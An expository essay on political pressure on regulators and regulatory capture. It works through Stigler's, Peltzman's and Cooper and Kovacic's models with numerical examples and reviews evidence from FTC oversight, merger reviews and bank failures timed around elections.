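# Political pressure on regulators, and whether markets or elections correct their errors

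## Regulators, their political overseers and the meaning of capture

James Cooper and William Kovacic (2012), in *Behavioral economics*, concluded that "regulatory bias seems likely to endure longer than firm bias". A regulator is a public agency, or the head of one, that sets or enforces rules for firms or officially evaluates their products. Bias here means an error that keeps leaning the same way, not prejudice or favouritism. Cooper (2012), in *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators*, a short version for policymakers, contrasted it with random mistakes, which average out over time and across people. Examples of bias are a firm that always overrates its chances in new markets and an agency head who always overrates whatever danger was in last month's news. Cooper and Kovacic expected the firm to lose its bias sooner, because customers and rivals penalize a firm for its errors more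 than anyone penalizes a regulator.

When Cooper and Kovacic's working paper appeared in 2011, Kovacic was a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, and Cooper was an attorney advisor there, according to Truth on the Market's *Cooper and Kovacic on Behavioral Economics and Regulatory Agencies* (2011). Other scholars had been using behavioral economics, the study of how real people depart from rational choice, to argue that government should correct the mistakes of consumers and firms. Cooper and Kovacic applied the same psychology to the officials who would make those corrections. Their claim is useful to opponents of regulation, but it can explain too little regulation as well as too much, since a regulator can persist in leaving a dangerous product alone or in harassing the makers of a harmless one.

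### Who a regulator answers to

Every regulator has a political overseer, meaning the president, minister or legislators who control her appointment, her budget and the hearings at which she must explain her decisions. In the United States, the president nominates the heads of federal agencies, the Senate confirms them, Congress approves their funding and congressional committees question them. Cooper and Kovacic list what an overseer can offer in return for the decisions he or she wants: later promotions, a bigger budget, fewer hearings and good press. An overseer can also withhold these. Some of the bargaining happens before the job begins, when a nominee seeking votes at her confirmation hearing makes public promises that are awkward to drop later.

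Political pressure is a political overseer's use of rewards and punishments to move a regulator away from the policy she thinks best. On this account, the overseer wants the politically expedient policy, meaning the one that most helps him at the next election. When gasoline prices rise suddenly, for example, a politician can look busy by demanding an investigation of market manipulation. Cooper and Kovacic think he is more likely to keep his seat than a politician who looks idle because he only explains that pump prices follow world supply and demand for crude oil, and that price controls would probably do harm.

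The investigation in that example is an output, a visible act of the agency such as a case or a rule. Its outcome is its effect on people's welfare, in this case whether drivers pay less a year later or queue at empty pumps. An overseer can count outputs within days, but outcomes take years to appear, and economists may disagree about them even then.

### How an industry bids for regulation

Firms want things from political overseers too. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler asked who gets to use the state's power to coerce, which even its mightiest citizen lacks. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products or officially fixed prices. Cash is the obvious thing to ask for, but it is often a poor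 choice. By Stigler's figures, quotas on oil imports cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. But existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer, and they did not have to share the quotas.

Stigler was sure that an informed public would have voted the quotas down, but they survived because nobody held that vote. A shopper makes a choice about bread or train tickets whenever she buys them, and only about things she uses, whereas a citizen votes rarely, on a whole bundle of policies at once, alongside millions of people who have no interest in most of them. Learning about any single policy takes her time and changes almost nothing.

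Texas Politics illustrates the imbalance with electricity prices, contrasting the few dollars a month that a household might lose with the millions at stake for the utility. To use invented numbers, suppose a rule adds $5 a month to the bills of a million homes. Each home loses $60 a year, which is hardly enough to justify an evening reading the tariff filings, let alone organising the neighbours. The utility gains $60 million a year, so it can spend a tenth of that on lawyers, campaign contributions and advertising and still keep $54 million. This is how a small group with much at stake can outspend a large group whose members each have little at stake, even when the large group loses more in total.

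Politicians have reason to accept an industry's bid for favours. Stigler argued that a legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would find all ten working to elect somebody more obliging. His only support against them would come from people who dislike oil quotas, people who dislike farm subsidies and people who dislike unnecessary navy shipyards, and these groups do not form a coalition large enough to keep him in office.

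Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the auction into algebra. His politician chooses policy to maximise a majority,

M = n·f − (N − n)·h,

where N is the number of voters, n the number who gain from the policy, f the net probability that a gainer supports the politician and h the net probability that a loser opposes him. Widening the circle of gainers raises n, but it also thins out the gain per head, so f falls. Spreading the cost over more losers keeps h low, because few people notice a small loss. With some ambiguities, which Peltzman works through, imperfect information and the costs of organising push the politician toward a small group of winners and a large group of payers.

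The same algebra implies that the winners get less than they would like. Suppose that buyers take 100 − p units of a good at price p and that making it costs nothing. The industry's profit is p(100 − p), which peaks at 2,500 when the price is 50. Cutting the price to 45 reduces profit to 2,475, a loss of 1 per cent. Consumer surplus, the total gap between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises from 1,250 to about 1,512, a gain of 21 per cent. Near the peak, a slightly higher price adds almost nothing to profit but still annoys voters, so a politician who needs support from both sides sets a price below the one a perfect cartel would choose. Peltzman found that full protection of producers would be politically worthwhile only if consumers' opposition did not grow at all as the price rose.

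He also expected politicians to divide each camp, favouring some consumers and taxing some producers. Stigler's own figures on the oil quotas fit this. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent. This pattern is hard to explain as cost-cutting but makes good sense if politicians wanted small refiners' votes.

### What it takes to prove capture

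Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though it is now closely associated with his name. They also think his sentence about regulation "as a rule" overstates his case. Industry fought much of the environmental and consumer regulation of the period and often lost. Within a few years of the article, the federal government was removing the barriers to entry in airlines and trucking that he had explained as benefits to incumbents. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found serious weaknesses in its logic and evidence. In a later passage, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman observes that industries often, perhaps mainly,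 resist new regulation, but then play a prominent part in what the agency does once it exists.

Later work has therefore treated capture as something that varies in degree and happens by several routes. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) surveys theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities. It covers bribes and campaign money, but also revolving doors (officials who come from the industry or hope to work in it), lobbying through selective information, coercive threats and influence over committees. In the closing chapter of the collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter find no compelling evidence for the older and more extreme diagnoses, and describe capture as "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional".

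Industry capture occurs when regulated firms use their influence to shift regulation toward their own benefit and away from the public's. An industry's approval of a rule is not enough to establish capture. Anyone who alleges it has to show that the firms gained, that the public lost, and that the firms caused both, but researchers often show only the gain and assume the rest.

Stigler's trucking study shows how inferring capture from policy outcomes can go wrong. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler found looser limits where the average railroad haul was longer. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so he inferred that the railroads had pressed for tight limits where trucks threatened them. Carrigan and Coglianese relay a rival explanation from Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states have long rail hauls because goods must travel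 far to reach people, and they also have emptier roads, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety could therefore have produced the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require evidence of what the railroads did and of what a disinterested legislature would have chosen.

That second item, the baseline, causes trouble even where the firms' influence is obvious. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 came about after a wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights. Legislators rushed through a statute to forestall the initiative, relying in part on wording and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements. Dickinson treats the episode as a warning about capture, yet he grants that the law expanded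 users' rights and he accuses nobody of bad faith. The public may have lost compared with the initiative, but it gained compared with having no privacy law. Whether the episode counts as capture depends on which comparison one makes, so nobody can check the charge unless the critic states the comparison.

A proven case of capture does not show that the public would be better off without the regulation. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against that inference because, although the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming, regulation is only sometimes worse than the problem it is meant to fix.

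### Pressure, capture and honest error

Stigler made little effort to distinguish legislators from the officials who work under them, which is another of Carrigan and Coglianese's complaints. Cooper and Kovacic's argument depends on that distinction, since a regulator and its overseer may want different things. It also depends on distinguishing three sources of bad policy that overlap in practice: pressure from an overseer, capture by an industry and the regulator's own mistakes.

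Suppose a legislature passes a law against price gouging that most voters support, and the head of the agency enforces it even though she expects it to cause shortages. This is not capture, because no firm has bent the rule to its own benefit. It need not be pressure either, because the law has changed her job and she may comply out of duty. Pressure begins when a committee chair lets her know that next year's budget depends on her bringing a gouging case that the law does not require. The two situations are hard to tell apart, since most orders are backed by the threat of dismissal and both can end in the same prosecution. Cooper and Kovacic would count both as departures from good policy, because they measure policy against long-run welfare as the regulator sees it and assume that voters tend to be short-sighted. A reader who thinks an elected legislature is entitled to make mistakes will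 want the agency to enforce the law and will see no error to correct in the first situation.

The regulator's judgment may also be the faulty one, in which case an overseer who threatens her budget is acting as a corrector should. Overseers can use the same powers to pressure a good regulator into error or to correct a bad one, so what elections reward matters a great deal to the argument.

Suppose a meat packer asks a senator to get an inspection called off, and the senator telephones the agency and mentions its budget. If the public ends up with worse meat, this is both pressure and capture. Pressure refers to how the agency was influenced, while capture also concerns who prompted the influence and who gained. Stigler would have found the episode unremarkable, since in his account an industry gives a political party votes and resources, and the party acts for it in return. Pressure and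 capture require different proof, however. The call and the threat establish pressure if the inspector thought the inspection worth making, but proving capture also requires evidence of the packer's request and the harm to the public. If the senator had called on his own initiative, because two thousand of his voters work at the plant, there would be pressure in the firm's favour but no capture.

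An agency can also err without pressure from politicians or firms. Cooper and Kovacic describe how the official who decides whether to challenge a merger often first learns of it from a staff memorandum requesting permission to investigate. Such memoranda argue for investigating, and the companies present their side much later. By then, she may read ambiguous documents as support for the case, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. If this happens in merger after merger, the agency has a regulator bias.

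Even a regulator's sincere mistake can overlap with capture or political pressure. A reply to Stigler in ProMarket's anniversary series argues that regulators' beliefs about consequences nearly always matter, so researchers should ask what information regulators receive and find credible. If the regulated firms supplied slanted information, a sincere official may be carrying out a captured policy. Her mistake may also please her political overseer. A popular but needless merger challenge wins the same approval whether she brought it from conviction or ambition, and Cooper and Kovacic admit that their formal model cannot distinguish the two motives.

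### The argument and its four conditions

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Political overseers can move regulators, and they want whatever helps them at the next election.
2. Regulators also make systematic errors of their own.
3. Competition corrects the systematic errors of firms quickly.
4. Nothing corrects the errors of regulators as well.

Therefore regulator bias lasts longer than firm bias.

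The conclusion strictly needs only premises 2 to 4. If regulators err systematically, and firms get rid of their errors faster than regulators do, then regulators' errors last longer, whatever overseers want. The claim about overseers supports the last premise. A regulator's superior can reward and dismiss her, and so is the natural person to correct her errors. If the superior is focused on the next election rather than long-run results, the superior may never correct them, or may push her in the wrong direction.

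The claim about firms draws on an observation that Cooper and Kovacic take from the economist Stefano DellaVigna. Unlike individual consumers, firms can specialise, hire consultants and learn from large data sets and capital markets. But firms learn from their mistakes only if the mistakes are costly, and a firm with little competition can make many without losing much money. Cooper and Kovacic therefore want sound antitrust enforcement, even though they suspect antitrust officials of intervening too often. The comparison favours the market only if at least the antitrust regulator does its job tolerably well.

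Corrective feedback is information and consequences that lead a decision-maker to correct an error, or lead to her replacement. Market feedback comes through prices, profits and the exit of failing firms, while electoral feedback comes through votes for or against the overseer. Cooper and Kovacic's discussion of why regulators fail to learn implies four requirements, though they do not list them: the error becomes visible, it does so soon, whoever made it suffers consequences, and somebody else replaces those who keep making it.

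A baker who puts too much salt in her bread meets all four conditions. Customers taste the salt, unsold loaves pile up within days, and she loses her own money. If she won't change the recipe, she closes and another baker takes over the shop.

Cooper and Kovacic argue that each step is weaker for a regulator. Measuring how a policy affected people's welfare is difficult, and agencies seldom try, so an error may never come to light. If it does, that happens late, because a case or rule can take several years to get through its final appeal. Regulators serve short terms, so the official responsible may have left by then, and consumers bear the cost either way. Agencies also rarely close, and a public body that keeps adopting harmful policies is less likely to disappear than a company that keeps making systematic mistakes.

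Unlike the other requirements, replacing people who persist in error works even if nobody learns anything. If a baker who insists on using the wrong amount of salt goes out of business, the town's bread improves even if she never changes her mind. Cooper and Kovacic argue that among regulators, this selection can favor those who make errors. Officials who care most about political rewards prosper, as one would expect, but so does a sincere official who believes she is independent and, because she is short-sighted, keeps bringing headline cases that leave consumers worse off. Her political overseer sees the outputs he wanted and keeps her on, while a colleague who weighed the long-run effects correctly and brought fewer cases has less to show at the next budget hearing.

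## How pressure and a regulator's own errors combine: the Cooper and Kovacic model

A regulator may bring a needless high-profile case out of ambition or because she sincerely misjudges what the public needs. Cooper and Kovacic include both possibilities in a simple algebraic model of how far a regulator gives way to her political overseer and how much her own mistakes add to the damage.

### A compromise between two policies

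Policies, written π, can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0, where an agency leaves an industry alone, to 100, where it intervenes at every opportunity. The regulator thinks that π* is the best policy for the public in the long run, and we assume for now that she is right. Her overseer wants πos, the politically expedient policy. She chooses a policy, πR, somewhere between the two.

Her choice depends on two numbers. The first, θ (theta), is the weight she gives to the public good. It lies between 0 and 1, and the remainder, 1 − θ, is the weight she gives to political rewards. The second, φ (phi), is the overseer's power to punish her. When φ is high, even a small departure from his wishes brings heavy punishment through budget cuts and hostile hearings.

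Moving away from either policy makes her worse off. Her utility, a measure of how satisfied she is with a policy, is

U = S − (θ/2)(πR − π*)² − ((1 − θ)/2)·φ·(πos − πR)²,

where S is the satisfaction she would have if the overseer happened to want the best policy and she adopted it.

The equation as first published appears to lack the two squares that its solution requires. Without them, each step from π* towards πos would bring the regulator a fixed loss and a fixed gain, so she would go all the way to whichever end suited her better. With the squares, the first step away from her own view does her almost no harm and each further step does more, so she compromises.

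She stops at the point where one more notch of strictness would cost her conscience exactly as much as it saved her in punishment:

θ(πR − π*) = (1 − θ)φ(πos − πR).

Solving for πR gives

πR = (θπ* + (1 − θ)φπos) / (θ + (1 − θ)φ).

This is a weighted average of the two policies, with weight θ on hers and (1 − θ)φ on the overseer's. If she does not care about political rewards (θ = 1), or if the overseer has no influence over her (φ = 0), she chooses π*.

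Suppose the best policy is 20, the overseer wants 80 and θ is 0.6, so the regulator cares somewhat more about the public than about her career. With φ = 1, she chooses 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44. If the overseer's power triples, so that φ = 3, but her beliefs and conscience stay the same, the numerator becomes 12 + 96 = 108, the denominator becomes 1.8, and she chooses 60.

Now let her be wrong about the best policy. Cooper and Kovacic write her estimate as απ*, where α is at least 1, so that her mistakes always lead her towards the overseer. If α is 1.5, she takes 30 for the best policy when it is really 20. She then chooses 50 with φ = 1 and 63.3 with φ = 3. (The article appears to print the formula for this case with one term upside down. Taken literally, it would give about 205 in the second case, on a scale that ends at 100.)

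Her 10-point mistake moves the policy by 6 points under the weaker overseer but by only 3.3 under the stronger one, because her judgment counts for less when he has more power over her. If politicians had no power over the agency, her mistake would move the policy by the full 10 points. The result in this example would still be better, because the policy would end up at 30 instead of 50 or 63.3.

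However, a mistake can do more harm under pressure even though it moves the policy less. Suppose that harm to the public grows with the square of the distance from the best policy, as the regulator's own discomfort does. Her mistake then adds 100 units of harm when φ is 0, 324 when φ is 1 and 278 when φ is 3. The added harm is greater under pressure because pressure has already moved the policy away from the best one.

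### Which way each bias pushes

The claim that α is at least 1 rests on a list of biases from the psychological literature. Cooper and Kovacic expect five of them to push a regulator towards the overseer's policy: availability, representativeness, hindsight, optimism and short-sightedness.

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by recent and striking examples, as when someone whose neighbour's house has just burned down overestimates the risk of a fire in their own. As an example among regulators, Cooper and Kovacic cite what Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler called the "pollutant of the month syndrome", in which publicity about a contaminant leads to rules that are too strict. Voters have the same habit, and politicians can exploit it. Cooper and Kovacic think this could explain why Germany decided to give up nuclear power after the 2011 nuclear accident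 in Japan. In their model, an alarming event can therefore raise both the regulator's estimate of the best policy and the policy that her overseer wants.

Representativeness is the habit of judging by resemblance while ignoring how common each possibility is. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people rated a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An antitrust official can make a similar mistake about exclusive dealing, where a supplier forbids its dealers to stock rival goods. The practice is common in competitive industries. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 such contracts harm competition, and that a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of the harmful contracts and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. The sign will appear in 40 harmful contracts and 190 harmless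 ones, so a contract that shows it has about a 17 per cent chance of being harmful. An official who ignores how rare harmful contracts are may put the chance near 80 per cent.

Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable once it has happened. Cooper gives the example of a company that loses its customers' data. The FTC must decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable before the breach, but the breach itself can seem to prove that they were not. Optimism leads a regulator to overestimate the chance that her intervention will succeed. Cooper describes a short-sighted regulator as one who prefers measurable activity that people will associate with her term to policies that produce benefits after she has left.

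Jeffrey Rachlinski and Cynthia Farina's *Cognitive Psychology and Optimal Government Design* (2002) compares what psychology and the economics of self-interested officials imply for the design of government. As Cooper and Kovacic report, Rachlinski and Farina described experts as short-sighted across subjects as well as across time: they concentrate on their own area and overlook what their policies do elsewhere. They also warned that availability, representativeness and loss aversion would lead Congress to the wrong problems and solutions, though specialised committees and long experience in office might reduce the effect. Cooper and Kovacic extend this warning to regulators, to the extent that regulators decide as laypeople do.

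Rachlinski and Farina distinguished agency heads, who may be political appointees without deep knowledge of the field, from career staff, who can supply expertise and experience. An agency head who follows her staff may estimate the best policy much more accurately than one who follows her instincts. Blumenthal, in *Expert Paternalism*, argues that experts decide better than laypeople even when they are subject to similar biases. His argument is compatible with the model, because Cooper and Kovacic assume a direction for the regulator's error but not a size. But anyone deciding whether an official should overrule a biased consumer needs to know how large the official's error is compared with the consumer's.

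The two remaining biases have no fixed direction. Status quo bias is an irrational attachment to existing policy, which slows change in either direction. Suppose new research raises the best policy from 20 to 30. With φ = 1, an unbiased regulator would move from 44 to 50, but one who feels that abandoning the old policy is a loss might stop at 47. If the research had lowered the best policy to 10, she would also have stopped short, perhaps at 41 instead of 38.

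In some fields, the status quo is strict. A new medicine stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so an official who does nothing keeps it banned. Brookings' *Behavioral Public Choice* uses drug approval as an example of officials' bias, contrasting the attention given to the potential risks of some drugs with the benefits that patients miss while they wait for others. The psychology behind status quo bias is also open to dispute. Part of the evidence for it is that people demand more money to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Cooper notes experiments by Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler in which this gap disappeared once the subjects properly understood the procedure.

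Confirmation bias can strengthen any opinion. An official who thinks that markets usually correct themselves will need more evidence than most before she brings a case, even if the first thing she reads about it is a request to investigate. Cooper and Kovacic still expect the bias to favour intervention slightly, because calls for action usually reach an agency head before arguments against it. Cooper and Kovacic (2012), in *Behavioral Economics and Its Meaning for Antitrust Agency Decision Making*, describe how companies increasingly visited FTC commissioners to explain their products when no investigation was under way, and interpret these visits as attempts to prevent a bias from forming.

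Their historical example concerns limits that manufacturers place on their dealers, such as a rule that each dealer may sell only within its own territory. In the 1960s the FTC and the Department of Justice persuaded the courts to prohibit many such limits. Economists then published work that supported a more tolerant approach, but the FTC kept prosecuting through the mid-1970s. It reconsidered only after the Supreme Court decided in 1977, in a private lawsuit, *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania*, that courts should weigh these limits case by case. The example is not conclusive, because Cooper and Kovacic mention in a footnote evidence that the Department of Justice had cut back its own cases before the ruling. Officials in both agencies were prone to the same human biases and could read the same economics, so psychology alone cannot explain why one agency changed course sooner.

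Cooper and Kovacic add that confirmation bias does more harm when the regulator's initial belief was wrong. A regulator who wrongly believes that a practice is usually harmful will misread the evidence and act against harmless examples of it. One who rightly believes that the practice is usually harmless, but believes it too firmly, will miss some harmful cases and still decide most cases correctly. This holds if missing a harmful case does about as much harm as intervening by mistake. If a practice is nearly always safe but occasionally disastrous, the overconfident regulator whose general belief is correct could do far more damage.

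Confirmation bias can also lead a regulator to believe sincerely in a policy she first adopted under political pressure. A nominee who wants senators' votes may announce a policy that mixes her own view with theirs. Once in office, she has a reason to interpret events as proof that her announcement was right. In the extreme case, she comes to believe in the announced policy entirely. Suppose she began by thinking 20 was best and, with θ = 0.6 and φ = 1, announced 44. If she now thinks 44 is best, her next compromise with the overseer is 58.4. If she comes to believe in that too, the one after it is about 67. The policy keeps moving towards the overseer's preferred 80, although his preference hasn't changed.

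### Why a regulator acts sooner than she planned

A regulator may judge a policy correctly and still lack the patience to wait for its benefits. Economists describe this kind of impatience with two discount factors. The ordinary one, δ, reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion for each further period of delay. The other, β, applies one additional reduction to everything in the future, however distant. A person with β below 1 sincerely plans to start going to the gym next month, then puts it off again when next month arrives.

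Cooper and Kovacic imagine a regulator who can announce a case in period 1, before her staff have done the research, or wait until period 2 to decide, perhaps against bringing a case at all. An early announcement earns her an immediate political benefit, b1. Waiting would leave consumers better off in period 2, and L is the amount they lose through her haste. When period 1 arrives, the political benefit is worth (1 − θ)φb1 to her, while the loss weighs only βδθL because it lies in the future. She announces early if

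L < (1 − θ)φb1 / (βδθ).

One period beforehand, both the benefit and the loss were still in the future. The extra cut, β, applied to both and cancelled out, so she would have set herself a lower limit:

L < (1 − θ)φb1 / (δθ).

Let b1 = 10, δ = 0.95, β = 0.7, φ = 1 and θ = 0.6. Planning ahead, the regulator would approve an early announcement only if the loss to consumers was below about 7.0. When the time comes, she accepts a loss of up to about 10.0. If the loss is 8, she plans to wait. But at that point the political benefit is worth 4 to her and she counts the loss as about 3.2, so she makes the announcement early.

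Impatience explains early action only when the loss is between 7 and 10. Below 7, a regulator with consistent preferences (β = 1) would also act early for the political benefit. A more powerful overseer widens the range in which the regulator's impatience makes her depart from her plan. With φ = 3, it runs from about 21 to 30. A stronger overseer therefore reduces the effect of the regulator's misjudgment of the best policy, but lets her impatience change her decision in more cases, because he increases the political benefit of acting early.

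Cooper and Kovacic report that they noticed this temptation among public officials. They trace part of the immediate reward to commentators and journalists, who often judge antitrust agencies by how many cases they prosecute, and to *Global Competition Review*'s annual ranking, which emphasises those counts. Rewarding results would work like a higher θ, and in this example a θ of 0.68 would be enough to bring the limit back to 7.0 at the moment of decision.

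### How much the authors assume

The model assumes that α is never below 1, so every misjudgment moves the regulator closer to the overseer. The conclusion that misjudgment has this effect therefore restates the assumption. Cooper and Kovacic admit that they risk a tautology, but reply that their assumption is more plausible than the alternative, that biases make regulators attend more closely to the best long-run policy.

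A bias could also push one regulator up the scale and another down, or push the same regulator up after a scandal and down after ten quiet years. Cooper and Kovacic come close to saying this later in the article, where they write that nobody can predict how a regulator with the full collection of biases will act. They then claim that her policy would match the best one only by chance, which is stronger than their own equation supports. If she always overestimates the best policy by half, and the best policy rises from 20 to 30, her choice with φ = 1 rises from 50 to 59, so her policy still responds to the facts even though she is wrong both times.

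In the model, a mistaken regulator and an ambitious one can choose the same policy, so their choices don't show which is which. The regulator who believes the best policy is 30, with θ = 0.6 and φ = 1, chooses 50. A colleague who knows that the best policy is 20, but whose θ is 0.5, also chooses 50. Better information would help only the first. Cooper and Kovacic attribute the problem to their assumption that bias and political reward push in the same direction.

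In principle, changing the overseer's power would distinguish the two regulators. If he lost all power over them, the first would settle at 30 and the second at 20. A researcher would therefore want to observe officials before and after a change in political control, and would also need an independent estimate of the best policy, which is rarely available.

Cooper and Kovacic further assume that the overseer favours intervention, partly because short-sighted voters demand it. He also needs to prove his worth to people who cannot easily observe what he achieves, so he makes himself look busy. They compare this with a study of football goalkeepers facing penalty kicks, who usually dive even though standing still is the better strategy.

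Both reasons explain why a politician wants visible action, but neither shows that the action must be stricter regulation. He can look just as busy by repealing a rule at a televised ceremony. He may also be serving an industry that wants to avoid inspection, as Stigler would have expected. Cooper and Kovacic's algebra allows for pressure to loosen regulation, because their scale runs from the best policy to the most populist one. "More populist" means "stricter" only in their examples, such as price controls and laws against price gouging.

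They also give the regulator just one overseer. Suppose she has two with equal power over her (φ = 0.5 each), and one wants 80 while the other wants 10. If she still thinks 20 is best and θ is still 0.6, she chooses 30. That is closer to the best policy than the 44 she chose when a single overseer who wanted 80 held all the power. Divided control can protect the public, but only if the overseers disagree and the best policy lies between their demands.

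### When the overseer wants less

In another example, a regulator of chemical plants has an overseer who wants new plants to open quickly. The best policy is 60 and the overseer wants 10. With θ still at 0.6, she chooses 40 if φ is 1 and 26.7 if φ is 3. Either choice gives the public too little protection. The effect of her own errors now depends on whether they make her more or less worried.

| Policy she thinks best | Policy she chooses, φ = 1 | Policy she chooses, φ = 3 |
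|---|---|---|
| 70 (alarmed after an accident) | 46 | 30 |
| 60 (correct) | 40 | 26.7 |
| 50 (complacent) | 34 | 23.3 |

Alarm now partly offsets the pressure, and complacency adds to it. Correcting the alarmed regulator's judgment without changing the overseer's power would lower the policy from 46 to 40, further from the correct 60. With φ = 1, she would have to believe that the best policy was about 93 to choose 60. With φ = 3, even a regulator convinced that the best policy was 100, the top of the scale, would choose only 40.

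The biases that Cooper and Kovacic group together no longer all push the regulator towards what the overseer wants. Availability and hindsight can make her stricter, but only after something has gone wrong. Short-sightedness helps the overseer, because prevention costs money today and an accident may not happen until somebody else runs the agency. Optimism also helps the overseer if she underrates the chance of a disaster during her own term. Representativeness can work either way, because it includes reading too much into small samples. Five years without an explosion may look like proof of safety even if explosions happen once in thirty years. Status quo bias inclines her to keep any lax rules she inherited. Impatience can lead her to approve a plant early for the immediate credit, just as it led her to announce a case too soon.

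An accident may frighten voters as well as the regulator, and then the overseer changes his mind too. If he moves from 10 to 50 while she believes that 70 is best, the policy with φ = 1 rises to 62, slightly above the level that is actually best. Once the accident leaves the news, he may return to 10, and her estimate may fall to 60 and then, after some quiet years, to 50. By then the policy has fallen to 34, although the plants are still as dangerous as on the day of the accident.

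## Evidence that regulators bend to pressure and err on their own

Politicians seldom put threats in writing, and a regulator who has given in to one has good reason to deny it. Researchers therefore look for cases where her overseer changed, or an election drew near, while her work stayed much the same. If her decisions changed too, pressure is a plausible explanation. Errors she makes without pressure are harder to detect, because a researcher has to know what the right decision would have been.

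### The FTC and its Senate subcommittee

In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission sued the largest American oil producers and cereal manufacturers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 it had a reputation for being out of control. The Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the rule on children's advertising and limited the agency's powers. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran argued that Congress had controlled the agency for most of the decade.

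Weingast and Moran argued that congressional hearings would be rare if agencies already did what their committees wanted, because a committee needs to punish only the agencies that disobey. Critics had treated the rarity of hearings as proof of neglect. To find out which explanation was true of the FTC, Weingast and Moran compared its choice of cases with the views of the senators who oversaw it.

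Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, presented the history of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as a test of whether the agency acted at its own discretion or Congress controlled it. They added a legislature to Stigler's and Peltzman's account of regulation. They measured senators' political views with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives to legislators. The scores predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. From 1964 to 1976, when the average score on the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee was higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer protection law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law meant to protect small businesses.

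After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from fourteen senators to six, only two of whom had sat on it the year before. Its average score fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. Weingast and Moran argue that the FTC was by then carrying out an agenda the departed senators had encouraged, and that their successors punished it for doing so.

The statistical estimates end in 1976, however, so they do not test this change. Weingast and Moran used them only to predict that such a fall in the score would sharply reduce the share of Truth in Lending cases. Senators and commissioners may also have been responding to the same public enthusiasm for consumer protection. In addition, Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act only in 1968, and an agency with a new law to enforce will bring cases under it whoever sits on the subcommittee.

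The political scientist Terry Moe raised a more basic objection in 1987. According to the study notes *Moe* on adambrown.info, he argued that this school of thought assumed congressional control and showed how it might work, but never showed why anyone should expect it. He also thought it neglected the other institutions that influence an agency, the presidency being an obvious example.

Even if the subcommittee got what it wanted, it may not have needed to press for it, because Michael Pertschuk, who became FTC chairman in 1977, already wanted to pursue consumer cases. He had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the consumer legislation that the agency enforced. Pressure is easier to see from 1979 onwards, when Congress halted work that he had continued despite the new subcommittee.

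### Merger reviews in committee members' districts

The FTC and the Department of Justice review large mergers, and the House and Senate judiciary committees oversee their antitrust work. Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2017) found that companies received more favourable reviews if they were based in the constituencies of powerful committee members.

This could happen without any pressure if companies in powerful politicians' districts happened to propose harmless mergers. Mehta and colleagues therefore looked at changes of politician that were probably unrelated to the local companies. They also repeated the comparison with powerful politicians who had no authority over the antitrust agencies. If the advantage comes and goes with a committee seat, and other kinds of political power do not bring it, merger quality is a less likely explanation.

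The politicians may have informed regulators rather than pressured them. A legislator may know things about a local market that the agency does not, such as which factories are about to close. A regulator who changes her mind after hearing this has learned something, even if the legislator controls her budget. Companies may also propose riskier mergers when they expect help, in which case the simple comparison would understate how much help they get.

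Cooper and Kovacic expected overseers to push regulators to intervene more, but here the politicians made the agencies more lenient. If antitrust officials intervene too often, as Cooper and Kovacic suspected, a legislator who gets a merger approved for his own reasons could bring the agency closer to the correct decision.

Current accusations of pressure on merger review concern the White House as well as Congress. Medill on the Hill's *Trump administration plays favorites as antitrust cases climb in value* (2026) reports that at a House hearing in January, Representative Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat, criticised President Trump's efforts to pressure the FTC. Nadler accused the White House of using merger review to bend the media to its will. This is an opponent's allegation about a few prominent deals. A researcher could test it by comparing reviews of media mergers with reviews of similar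 mergers in industries the president ignores, and checking whether any difference appeared only after he took office.

### Bank failures before elections

When a bank closes, its shareholders, employees, borrowers and depositors with balances above the insurance limit suffer at once. Most of them live nearby and vote. If the authorities wait, the losses may grow, but an insurance fund spreads the extra cost across the country. A politician facing an election therefore has reason to hope the closure will come afterwards.

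Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, looked for such delays before elections for governor in American states. The law fixes the dates of these elections, which differ from state to state, so trouble at a bank cannot affect when an election is held. Liu and Ngo began by counting the 3,995 bank failures that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, recorded from 1934 to 2012.

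| Bank failures | 12 months before an election | 12 months after |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 941 | 963 |
| Crisis years (1986–1992 and 2007–2010) | 705 | 577 |
| Other years | 236 | 386 |

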